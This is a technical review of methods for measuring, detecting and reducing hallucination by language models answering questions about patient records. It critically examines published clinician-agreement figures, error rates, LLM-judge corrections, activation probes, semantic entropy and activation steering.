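The LLM judge gave the lower total, but the difference of three could easily be due to chance. The split by type is the opposite of what we would expect from the methods, since concept matching should be better at finding unsupported conditions than contradictions. MedCAT probably contributed little to the drop in contradictions, because revision without a detector reduced them almost as much.

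None of these methods settles what to do when the record doesn't mention something. When a model writes that Jane is allergic to penicillin and her allergy list doesn't include it, the list contradicts the claim only if staff keep it complete. The same problem arises when a model writes that Jane has no history of heart disease and her notes never mention her heart. A hospital could decide to treat some sections, such as allergies, as complete and to draw no conclusions from what is missing elsewhere. The people and models doing the labelling need to follow the same rule.

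### Agreement with clinicians

VeriFact has the most extensive comparison with clinicians. Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they used the doctor's account of the hospital stay and a second account written by Llama 3.1 70B. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 sentences and atomic claims, and three clinicians labelled each item. VeriFact was measured against the majority verdict, and additional clinicians resolved the cases in which all three differed. The dataset's current release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), matches the final journal article and has 13,070 items.

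| Text | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Doctor-written, atomic claims | 73.3% | About 65% |
| Doctor-written, sentences | 66.6% | About 67% |

These figures come from the preprint. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives a best agreement of 93.2% for the final version in the journal *NEJM AI*. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at checking facts against the record.

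The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two columns measure different things. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. The average clinician therefore disagrees with the majority about half as often as with another clinician. That means clinicians matched the majority on about 94% of model-written atomic claims, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact, and on about 92% of sentences, compared with 92.7%. This calculation somewhat overstates the clinicians' agreement, since their own votes helped form the majority. A fair test would compare both VeriFact and each clinician with the verdict of other clinicians.

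Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well VeriFact finds hallucinations, because most claims in the model-written text were supported. VeriFact uses "Not Addressed" for claims that the record does not mention and "Not Supported" for claims that the record contradicts or only partly supports. In one of its best configurations, VeriFact labeled no model-written sentences "Not Addressed", yet its agreement with clinicians was above 90%.

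The boundary between "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed" is unclear in one of the paper's examples. VeriFact divided a summary of a patient with a bile duct infection into 30 claims and labelled 27 of them "Supported". It labelled a history of cardiomyopathy "Not Supported" and vomiting "Not Addressed", in both cases because the retrieved facts did not mention them. The remaining claim was clearly wrong, because it gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting the patient on a breathing tube, while the notes gave a planned procedure.

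Clinicians also disagreed about these labels. Among model-written atomic claims that at least one clinician labelled "Not Supported", agreement between clinicians was 34.0%. If the clinicians had split two to one on every such claim, agreement would have been 33%, so all three can rarely have agreed that a claim was unsupported. The majority label is therefore least reliable for claims that may be unsupported, which matter most in a study of hallucination.

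Merging the two negative labels raised VeriFact's agreement on the doctor-written accounts to 79.2% for atomic claims and 78.5% for sentences. A study that only has to count hallucinations can safely merge them, but a clinician correcting a note would still want to know which claims conflict with the record. The remaining disagreement on doctor-written text arose because the doctors had talked to patients and read notes that MIMIC-III does not include, so many of their statements had no support in the notes available for checking. A hospital should expect the same problem if its checker has access to only part of the record.

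Two other problems limit how far a hospital can rely on these results. In the preprint, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them and judged them, so it may have overlooked some of its own mistakes. The newer dataset includes verdicts from nine judge models, so other researchers can test this. VeriFact also does not check for omissions.

CuraView's results look strong on a different task, finding errors that were introduced deliberately. Ye and colleagues used 250 patients from Discharge-Me, a set of discharge summaries, and kept 50 patients with 1,103 sentences for testing. A language model introduced errors of seven types, such as changing a blood glucose of 96 to 196, and a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model then looked for them. It found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the sentences it flagged as contradictions were correctly flagged, for an F1 of 0.831. Two simpler checking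 methods scored 0.639 and 0.631.

Planted errors may be easier to find than a model's natural mistakes, and errors are probably more common in the test than in practice. If one test sentence in five contained a contradiction, the reported precision would imply that CuraView wrongly flagged about 7% of the other sentences. If only 1.47% of sentences were wrong, as in the study by Asgari and colleagues discussed below, only about one flag in six would be correct at the same error rates. A clinician who had to dismiss five false alarms for every real error might soon stop reading the flags.

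### Why published rates differ

Published hallucination rates range from under 2% to over 40%. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) asked emergency doctors to review 100 summaries that GPT-4 had written, each based on a single note (*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*). The table compares their result with those of Asgari and colleagues and *Med-HEAL*.

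| Study | Text | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 notes from consultations | Sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 summaries of emergency notes | Summaries with at least one hallucination | 42% |
| *Med-HEAL* | BioMistral-7B answers about discharge summaries | Answers judged wrong | 36.2% |
| *Med-HEAL* | Qwen3-8B answers to the same questions | Answers judged wrong | 7.6% |

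Hallucination rates can differ widely just because one is counted per sentence and another per note or answer. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences, or about 191, and classed 44% of the hallucinations as major. If hallucinations occurred independently at the 1.47% rate, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one, almost the same as the share of BioMistral's answers that were wrong. Hallucinations probably cluster in the same notes, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a hospital that reads 1.47% as the chance of a faulty note would badly underestimate that chance.

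The error rate also depends on the definition of an error. Williams and colleagues counted a false detail as a hallucination only if the correct value was not in the original note. They counted other false details as inaccuracies, which affected 10% of the summaries. Between 42% and 52% of the summaries had at least one of the two kinds of error, depending on how many had both.

However, 15 of the 48 hallucinations listed in the study came from de-identification. Software had removed text from the notes, and GPT-4 filled in the gaps. Intact notes would not have these gaps, so the 42% may overstate the rate in practice. The most dangerous error in the study was of this kind. GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the real diagnosis was a migraine. Most of the other hallucinations concerned follow-up care, such as appointments that nobody had arranged, and the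 doctors generally rated their potential for harm as low.

In *Med-HEAL*, GPT-4o judged whether each answer conveyed the same key facts as a reference answer written for the question, but did not check the answer against the record. If the reference answer on Jane's allergies is "Percocet", the judge could accept "Percocet and penicillin" because it includes the key fact. Omissions also count as errors, so the true hallucination rate could be higher or lower than 36.2%.

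The error rate also depends heavily on the model. In a comparison of five models on the same questions with the same judge, Qwen3-8B was wrong 7.6% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 10.9% and BioMistral 46.2%. These are all small models, so even a hospital with only one graphics card could run a model with a much lower error rate than BioMistral's.

Comparable rates for the strongest current models are hard to find. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score in the benchmark by Kim and colleagues came from multiple-choice questions. In free text, Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues counted 36 hallucinations in GPT-5's discharge instructions and 29 in those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Llama isn't necessarily safer, because clinicians rated GPT-5's text as more relevant (4.08 against 3.23), and GPT-5 may have made more errors because it included more of what patients need. A fair comparison would require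 a rate, such as hallucinations per claim.

No one seems to have published a hallucination rate for chart question answering during routine hospital care either. The closest work is on summaries. *Evaluating hospital course summarization* tested a model built into the record system at NYU Langone Health, using patients admitted in December 2023. Ten resident doctors edited accounts of hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or the model had written them, and the study compared how much editing each kind needed. That is useful evidence about drafting notes, but a doctor who asks about a patient's allergies may act on the answer without editing or checking it. A hospital that already runs a chart assistant could measure its hallucination rate by having clinicians check a random sample of real answers against the full record.

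### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An LLM judge makes mistakes, so the accuracy it reports differs from the true accuracy. *Med-HEAL* corrects for this with a standard formula from medical testing. Let *p* be the true share of correct answers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accuracy that the judge reports is then

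observed = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The two rates come from 100 answers that three medical students labelled, with the majority label taken as the truth. GPT-4o marked as correct 83 of the 87 correct answers, for a TPR of 0.954, and 2 of the 13 wrong ones, for an FPR of 0.154. Correcting BioMistral's observed accuracy of 63.8% with these rates gives (0.638 − 0.154) / (0.954 − 0.154), or 60.5%.

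This result is very uncertain because the FPR was estimated from only 13 wrong answers, which gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 42%. The formula gives a true accuracy of about 65% at the lower limit and 41% at the upper, and uncertainty in the other numbers would widen this range. If the students had labelled 100 wrong answers and found an FPR of 15%, the range would have been about 56% to 63%.

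The students' verdicts were not a firm standard either. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.287, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One student, who had not started clinical training, was consistently stricter than the other two. GPT-4o matched the majority on 94 of the 100 answers, more often than any single student did, but a different panel might have produced a different majority.

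The paper also has several inconsistencies that affect how much weight the correction can bear:

- The table of judge errors gives 2 as the number of wrong answers that GPT-4o correctly rejected, but the formula uses 11. The figure of 11 must be right, because it fits the row total of 13 and the reported 94% agreement.
- The text describes the sample as 63% accepted and 37% rejected by GPT-4o, to match its verdicts on the full dataset. In the table, GPT-4o rejects only 15 of the 100 answers. If the table describes a different sample, its error rates may not apply to BioMistral's answers.
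- BioMistral's corrected accuracy appears elsewhere as 48.1%. This comes from the 53.8% observed in the comparison of five models and not from the 63.8% in the main dataset.
- For BioMistral, *Med-HEAL*'s method of having a model criticise and revise its own answers lowered observed accuracy from 53.8% to 50.8%, yet the corrected figures show a rise from 48.1% to 50.4%. The formula can't turn a fall into a rise if the error rates stay the same, so the two sets of figures must differ in some other way.

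The formula is still useful for testing a remedy such as steering. With *Med-HEAL*'s error rates, it multiplies every difference in accuracy by 1.25, so an observed gain of four points becomes five. This assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on steered and unsteered answers. But steering may change how a model writes, for example by making its answers shorter or more cautious, and the judge may grade those answers differently even if they are no more accurate. Researchers who use an LLM judge should therefore have clinicians label samples of both steered and unsteered answers, with enough wrong answers in each sample to estimate the judge's error rates on each set.

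## Detecting hallucination from a model's internal activity

Checking an answer against the record requires searching the notes and usually running a second model. A probe can require much less computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Probes can partly predict which medical exam questions a model will get wrong, but they would work less well in a hospital than the headline figures suggest. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and general documents rather than patient records.

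### Building a probe

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, describe a typical probe for medical questions. They gave a model thousands of questions and recorded the activations of each layer's feed-forward neurons at the end of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 14,336 numbers per layer for each question. They labelled each of the model's answers right or wrong, then fitted a logistic regression, which turns the activations into a probability:

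P(wrong) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights (one per neuron), *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until wrong answers tend to get high probabilities and right answers low ones. The researchers first rescaled each neuron's activations to the same average and spread, so that neurons with large values would not dominate. They also penalised large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. They fitted a separate probe at every layer and kept the best one, which came from a layer between 10 and 17, depending on the model.

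The paper describes the position of these measurements inconsistently. Its methods section gives the position as the last token of the prompt, but an appendix calls the same position the first generated token and lists the prompt separately. The first token of a multiple-choice answer may already be the chosen letter, so the two positions could hold different information. The scores are close, however. Llama's AUROC is 0.863 at one position and 0.843 at the other.

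A probe at the end of the prompt can only estimate whether the model is likely to get the question wrong. If a clinician asks what Jane Doe is allergic to, the model may correctly write "Percocet" on one run and add an invented penicillin allergy on the next, but the activations at the end of the prompt are identical both times. A system could use the probe to decline before it writes anything, but it needs activations from the answer itself to find the invented allergy.

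Developers have to test a probe on examples it was not trained on. Vankadaru and colleagues divided their questions into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until every part had been the test set. Choosing the best layer by its test score slightly favours layers that scored well by chance. It is cleaner to make such choices on a separate validation set. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) does this, splitting its data 70:10:20 into training, validation and test sets. With patient records, all questions about one patient should go into the same set. Otherwise the probe could score well by recognising patients whose questions tend to be answered wrongly, rather than by detecting hallucination.

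*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) adds trainable vectors to the model's input to make the activations easier to classify, and reports better results than standard linear probes on trivia, mathematics and medical exam questions.

### Results on medical questions

Vankadaru and colleagues tested three medical models and one general model, Llama-3.1-8B, on four datasets. MedMCQA and MedQA contain multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The other two are sets of questions about published research from PubMedQA, one with 1,000 questions labelled by experts and a much larger one generated automatically. The study counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, and none of the datasets contains patient records. A good score therefore shows that a probe can predict failures of medical knowledge or reasoning, but not whether it can predict that a model will misreport a patient's allergies.

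The figures below are AUROCs, except the share of wrong answers. The "best earlier method" is the strongest of three published detectors that also use activations.

| Model | Answers wrong | Probe | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Best earlier method | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 44.6% | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.736 |
| Meditron-7B | 55.7% | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.497 |
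| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 57.3% | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.745 | 0.266 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.792 | 0.764 |

The probe did better than every earlier method on every model, though only by 0.02 to 0.07. It used the neurons that individually best separated right from wrong answers, but this selection mattered only for sets of fewer than about 50 neurons. With about 300, random neurons did as well. The information is therefore spread over many neurons that largely duplicate one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a few special hallucination neurons. This redundancy may also help explain why changing the selected neurons did not reliably correct the models' answers.

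Overfitting is the likely reason that 500 random neurons do better than the whole layer that contains them, since a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. In *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), a study of answers based on supplied documents, one unrestricted probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.801 on new answers. Compressing the activations to 512 numbers raised the score on new answers to 0.894, and a stronger penalty on large weights worked at least as well. A developer who gets a poor result from a whole layer should try these fixes before searching for special neurons.

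### How much of the score comes from the dataset

The headline AUROCs pool all four datasets, but the models' error rates differ widely between them. Meditron was wrong on 74.2% of MedQA questions but only 4.7% of the generated PubMedQA questions. A probe could therefore get a good pooled score just by detecting which dataset a question came from.

The second column of figures below shows the AUROC, calculated from the paper's error rates, of a hypothetical detector that uses only the dataset a question comes from. It gives every question in a dataset the same score, with higher scores for datasets with more errors.

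| Model | Pooled probe | Dataset alone (calculated) | Within MedMCQA | Within MedQA | Within PubMedQA (expert) | Within PubMedQA (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.72 | 0.722 | 0.661 | 0.868 | 0.954 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.77 | 0.612 | 0.582 | 0.852 | 0.939 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.76 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.778 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.67 | 0.859 | 0.785 | 0.834 | 0.974 |

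For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the dataset a question comes from predicts wrong answers nearly as well as the probe does. Flagging every exam question would catch 95% of Meditron's wrong answers, and 73.1% of the flags would be correct. When the probe is set to catch 90%, 73.9% of its flags are correct. This comparison is an inference from the paper's tables, not one of its findings. It doesn't prove that the probe works by detecting the dataset, but it makes the pooled figure poor evidence that the probe does anything else.

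Llama-3.1's probe, by contrast, scores 0.859 within MedMCQA alone, so the dataset can't explain its result. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA may differ because they were mostly guessing. They were wrong on 71–75% of exam questions, and random guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time. If so, whether an answer was right was largely luck, and nothing in the activations could predict it.

Pooling may also explain why PMC-LLaMA scored only 0.266 for token probability, meaning it was usually more confident when it was wrong. This would happen if the model were more confident on exam questions than on PubMedQA, whether or not its answers were right. Vankadaru and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79, and took this as evidence that hallucination has a simple internal structure. But a direction that separated exam questions from PubMedQA questions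 could score about as well for some of the models.

Rathmayr and colleagues handle this problem better. They report an AUROC of 0.894 for their best probe on the pooled data, but 0.857 when averaged over the six models that wrote the answers. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. The probe still scored 0.881 when they compared only answers of similar length, so length explains little of its performance. A study of patient records should run the same checks for the number of notes, the type of question and the hospital department.

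### Transfer to new questions

A hospital would probably want to train a probe on public data and use it on its own patients. Vankadaru and colleagues tested an easier version of this by training on one dataset and testing on each of the others. Averaging their results gives the following AUROCs.

| Model | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.75 | 0.57 |
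| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Llama's probe transferred fairly well between the two exams (0.762 in one direction and 0.821 in the other), but when trained on PubMedQA it scored only 0.54 to 0.59 on exam questions. All three datasets contain medical questions with short answers, so switching to a question about the contents of Jane's notes would be a much bigger change than switching between them.

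Transfer between subjects is also poor. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained neuron-based classifiers on six subjects, including law, finance and science but not medicine. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a classifier had been trained on and 0.563 on the others. Law and science were a partial exception, since classifiers trained on either one scored about 0.7 on the other. Some classifiers did much worse than guessing on a new subject. One trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones.

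Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. This may be right, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The finance task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence and the code task is to spot security flaws, so "hallucination" in those tasks means a wrong classification. Some test sets had as few as 26 examples, which makes the most extreme scores unreliable. The classifiers were also trained on only 1,000 questions per subject, with hundreds of thousands of neurons to select from, and retraining with a different random seed changed much of the selection. They may have failed to transfer partly because they relied on incidental features of their training data.

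Either way, a hospital should expect to label answers about its own records. Rathmayr and colleagues provide some evidence that this is worth the effort. Their probes did much better when trained on 15,090 human-labelled answers with their source passages than when trained on far more question-answering examples without passages. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the advantage was still 0.08 to 0.21 after they removed the largest other difference between the probes.

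### False alarms when errors are rare

The results for Llama-3.1 show how much a probe's usefulness depends on the error rate. The model answered 20.8% of the pooled questions wrongly. With the probe's threshold set to catch 80% of these errors, 47.1% of the flagged answers were wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the probe would catch 166 of the 208 errors and wrongly flag 187 of the 792 correct answers, a false positive rate of 23.6%.

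Now suppose that the model gets only 2% of answers wrong, and that the probe still catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 23.6% of correct answers.

| Share of answers wrong | Errors per 1,000 answers | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.8% | 208 | 166 | 187 | 47% |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 231 | 6.5% |

A clinician would have to dismiss about 14 false alarms for every real error. For half of the flags to be correct at a 2% error rate, the probe could wrongly flag only about 1.6% of correct answers, which is far stricter than the 23.6% it achieved. The general formula is

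precision = *eR* / (*eR* + (1 − *e*)*F*),

where *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *R* is the share of errors caught and *F* is the false positive rate. The real rates would change with the questions, so the example only shows the size of the problem.

Comparing precision between models can also mislead, because precision depends on how often each model is wrong. Llama has a better probe and better answers than Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, but its precision is lower. Vankadaru and colleagues write that Meditron and PMC-LLaMA do best on this measure, since about 74% of their flags are correct when the probe catches 90% of errors, against 41% for Llama. But more than half of those two models' answers are wrong, so flagging every answer would give a precision of 56–57%.

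Rathmayr and colleagues found a similar drop in a direct test. With a fixed threshold, their best probe had an F1 score of 0.763 on the pooled data, where 34.9% of answers contained unsupported content, but only about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where about 10% did. A hospital therefore has to set the threshold on its own data, and should set it again when it changes the model.

### Measuring the model's uncertainty

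Uncertainty methods need no labelled answers for training. The simplest uses the probability that the model assigned to the words it wrote, assuming that low probability signals a likely error. Another uses token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. With both methods, uncertainty about wording can look like uncertainty about facts. For example, a model may split its probability between "Jane is allergic to Percocet" and "Percocet is the only listed allergy", even though both sentences name the same allergy.

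Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. The system asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If ten answers about Jane's allergies all mean "Percocet", the entropy is 0. If six mean "Percocet" and four "Percocet and penicillin", it is 0.67 (using natural logarithms), which suggests that at least one of the answers is a guess.

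Semantic entropy can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. If the clinician wrongly says that Jane's potassium is 6.2 and the model accepts it in all ten answers, the entropy is 0 and the answer looks safe. The method is therefore better at detecting spontaneous fabrication than false-claim acceptance, although the model can also invent the same allergy every time if it strongly associates penicillin with allergy lists.

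Semantic entropy is also slow. Rathmayr and colleagues cite a running time five to ten times that of generating a single answer, which takes seconds, while their own probes took between 60 and 198 milliseconds. The extra time does not seem to improve detection. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for a linear probe on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text.

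The evidence on token probability is mixed. It scored 0.764 for Llama-3.1 in the medical comparison above, which is respectable for a method that needs almost no extra computation. But *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B and found that token probability performed close to chance on all six datasets. A developer should still measure it first, because a probe is only worth training if it can do better.

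### Long answers and supplied documents

In a long answer, a probe has to find the false part, so Obeso and colleagues trained theirs to score every token. A language model with web search first went through thousands of long answers and labelled each name, date, citation or similar item as supported or not. The probe then learned to predict these labels from the activations, and each item received the score of its highest-scoring token. Using the highest score makes sense because an error is often concentrated in a few characters, such as the last digits of a birth year. The probes clearly outperformed uncertainty methods on HealthBench, a set of health questions with long answers.

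Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but not the reverse. This is another reason to doubt that a probe trained on exam questions would work on a summary of a patient's stay. In a test with planted errors, the model that produced their labels found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. A more important problem for clinical use is that a web search can't confirm whether a particular patient is allergic to penicillin, so a probe for patient records needs labels that come from the records.

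The study by Rathmayr and colleagues is closer to this task. They used RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people marked every unsupported passage in answers based on supplied documents. A second model, which they call the observer, reads the documents, the question and the finished answer, and the probe uses the observer's activations averaged over the answer. A hospital could therefore check answers from a commercial model whose activations it can't see. The probe's AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 across four observers. When the researchers asked the same observers directly whether the answer was supported, the AUROC was only 0.418 to 0.728, although they tried just one prompt and a better one might narrow the gap.

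The probes' performance depended heavily on which tokens were used. Averaging over the whole answer worked better than using any single token position tested. The last token of the prompt was almost useless, at about 0.52, because the observer had not yet reached the answer. The probes were weakest on summaries (0.770 to 0.838), the task most like summarising a hospital stay. All the documents were short, with the longest input filling about two thirds of a 4,096-token limit, and none of the testing used medical text.

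Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached the opposite conclusion on the same dataset, RAGTruth. They report that every method they tried scored between 0.43 and 0.57, including two supervised probes that reached 0.91 on another dataset. The amount of training data probably explains much of the conflict. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 RAGTruth examples (80% of their 500), while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes had 49,164 inputs, a great many for so few examples, and the other used only the last token of the answer. Their results table also contradicts the range they report, since it lists one method at 0.78 on RAGTruth and another at 0.39. Rathmayr and colleagues' higher scores are more convincing, but they suggest that a hospital would need thousands of labelled answers rather than hundreds.

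Hussain and Kantarcioglu point out that many test datasets pair a correct answer with a hallucinated one written for the dataset, and the two can differ in style as well as truth. On MedHallu, a medical dataset of this kind, a simple comparison of the texts scored 0.71 without using any activations. On HaluEval, which is also built this way, one of their probes scored 0.96 on the prepared answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

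The same problem could affect contrastive pairs about Jane. If every faithful ending begins with "No" and every unfaithful one with "Yes", a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting agreement. It might miss a penicillin allergy that the model invents in reply to a neutral question, because that answer doesn't express agreement. Developers can train a probe on such pairs, but they should test it on answers the model wrote freely.

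Some methods for clinical text use attention instead of a trained probe. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly each summary sentence draws on particular source sentences. For every word the model writes, the method averages the attention over all layers and heads and finds the source sentence that receives the most. A summary sentence gets a low score if its words have no clear source. *AgenticSum* (2026) uses a similar signal for clinical summaries but adds a language model that checks each passage against the source, because attention to a passage doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. For example, a model could attend closely to "Percocet" in a patient's allergy list while writing "penicillin".

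Yan and colleagues tested their method on radiology reports and on conversations between doctors and patients. Its AUROC was 0.767 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, but only 0.586 for Qwen3-8B, a general model. They suggest that medical training makes attention more informative, but the two models differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish this. Measuring how similar each sentence was to the source text did about as well for the medical model (0.764) and better for the general one (0.697).

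Even so, the medical model's scores were good enough to be useful. Withholding the 20% of sentences with the lowest scores raised the share of fully supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. Out of 3,000 sentences, that means withholding about 490 that were not fully supported and 110 that were, while leaving in about 660 that were not fully supported. Roughly four in five of the withheld sentences were therefore correctly withheld, but the method missed more than half of the errors. Precision was high partly because errors were common. The study counted partly supported sentences as unfaithful, and 38% of all sentences were not fully supported. An LLM judge supplied the labels, and the researchers checked only 100 of them by hand.

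## How to build a steering intervention

Steering is meant to make the model write a better answer, whereas a detector can only flag a hallucination or hold back an answer. It works by pushing the model's activations towards those that accompany faithful answers. The developer has to decide which activations to change, in which direction, how far and when. Tripathi and colleagues made all these choices for questions about patient records, using two open models, MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-3-12B.

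Their system builds on a method from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which made models more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads as the model generated text. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. The questions come with no source text, so the result shows that such a shift can change what a model claims about the world, but not that it makes the model more faithful to a record.

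*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) describes a simpler method, which adds one vector to the residual stream at one layer. The residual stream is the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and updates. Most later steering methods are variations on one of these two designs.

### Writing the contrastive pairs

Tripathi and colleagues wrote 200 contrastive pairs for hallucination, 200 for sycophancy and 200 for both together. They used 140 of each set to build the steering, 20 to choose its strength and 40 to test it.

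When the developer subtracts one set of activations from the other in a pair such as the earlier one about naproxen, the effect of the shared record and question largely cancels out. Any consistent difference between the endings remains, including any the developer didn't want. If every faithful ending disagrees with the user, the direction may just represent disagreement, and the steered model could reject true claims too. The developer can easily guard against this by including pairs in which the user is right and the faithful ending says so.

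The multiple-choice format of Panickssery and colleagues controls the wording more tightly. Its two texts are identical except for the last letter, A or B, which selects one of two answers. Because the letter itself changes the activations, it must not consistently match the behaviour. Anand and colleagues adapted the format to supplied passages and made A the faithful answer in half of the examples and B in the other half, so that the effect of the letter cancels in the average. A clinical assistant writes sentences rather than letters, however, so the developer has to check that the direction still works in free text.

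The variety of the pairs may matter more than their number. Li, Patel and colleagues found useful heads and directions with as few as 40 samples, and Anand and colleagues found that extra examples soon stopped helping. But 200 pairs all about allergies might produce a direction that doesn't help with questions about lab values.

To reduce spontaneous fabrication, a developer would need pairs with neutral questions. For example, the question could be "What is Jane allergic to?", with "Percocet" as the faithful ending and "Percocet and penicillin" as the unfaithful one. The developer can build such pairs from the model's own answers. If the model answers the same question ten times and invents an allergy in three answers, the developer can match those three with faithful ones.

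Steering may also work without new pairs. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested directions that other researchers had built for role-playing. Steering two models towards doubtful or scrutinising characters reduced sycophancy, even though the directions were not built from sycophancy data. A sceptical character might not help when the model invents an allergy, because the user has made no claim to doubt.

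### Choosing where to intervene

Tripathi and colleagues ran the training pairs through the model and recorded the output of every attention head. They fitted a separate probe to each head and ranked the heads by how accurately their probes distinguished faithful from unfaithful endings. They then took the top 48 heads for hallucination and the top 24 for sycophancy, tested each by removing it, and kept only those whose removal lowered the "behaviour score". In the paper's example, four hallucination heads remain in MedGemma, in layers 24, 26, 28 and 30.

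The ranking has to use held-out examples, because a linear probe on a head's 256 numbers can perfectly fit almost any labelling of the 280 training texts. Li, Patel and colleagues held out a fifth of their data and found that many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Tripathi and colleagues don't state which examples they used for the ranking.

The removal test is valuable because a head can reflect a behaviour without causing it. But the paper doesn't specify whether the behaviour score measures hallucination or resistance to it. If removing a head lowers the score, the head contributes to hallucination under the first reading but helps the model resist false claims under the second. A developer who repeats the test should also remove random heads as a control. The test can also miss important heads, because when two heads have the same function, removing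 either one may change very little.

A simpler option is to steer at each layer in turn and keep the one with the largest effect. Panickssery and colleagues did this with 50 held-out questions for each behaviour, and the best layer in Llama 2 7B was layer 13 or one close to it. This method measures the effect of steering directly, but it shifts the whole residual stream at that layer, including parts unrelated to hallucination, whereas a head-based method leaves most heads alone.

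*GAPS* (2026) steers selectively at a single layer. It models each neuron's usual activations with one bell curve for the wanted behaviour and another for the unwanted one. While the model writes, it shifts a neuron's activation only if that activation is more likely under the unwanted curve. The paper's examples are toxic text and mentions of a forbidden concept, which may be easier to locate in individual neurons than a false statement about a patient.

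### Steering learned features

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, used such features to steer three models that write chest X-ray reports. Their dictionaries had 32,768 features, with at most 64 active for any token.

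They chose features by effect. In each of four layers, they first kept about 500 features whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then switched off one feature at a time while the model wrote reports on 100 X-rays, and calculated

Δ = errors per report without the feature − errors per report with it.

A feature with a negative Δ contributes to errors, so it was set to zero during steering. A feature with a positive Δ helps prevent errors, so it was doubled. Δ was calculated separately for false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severity, because the same feature often reduced one kind of error and increased another.

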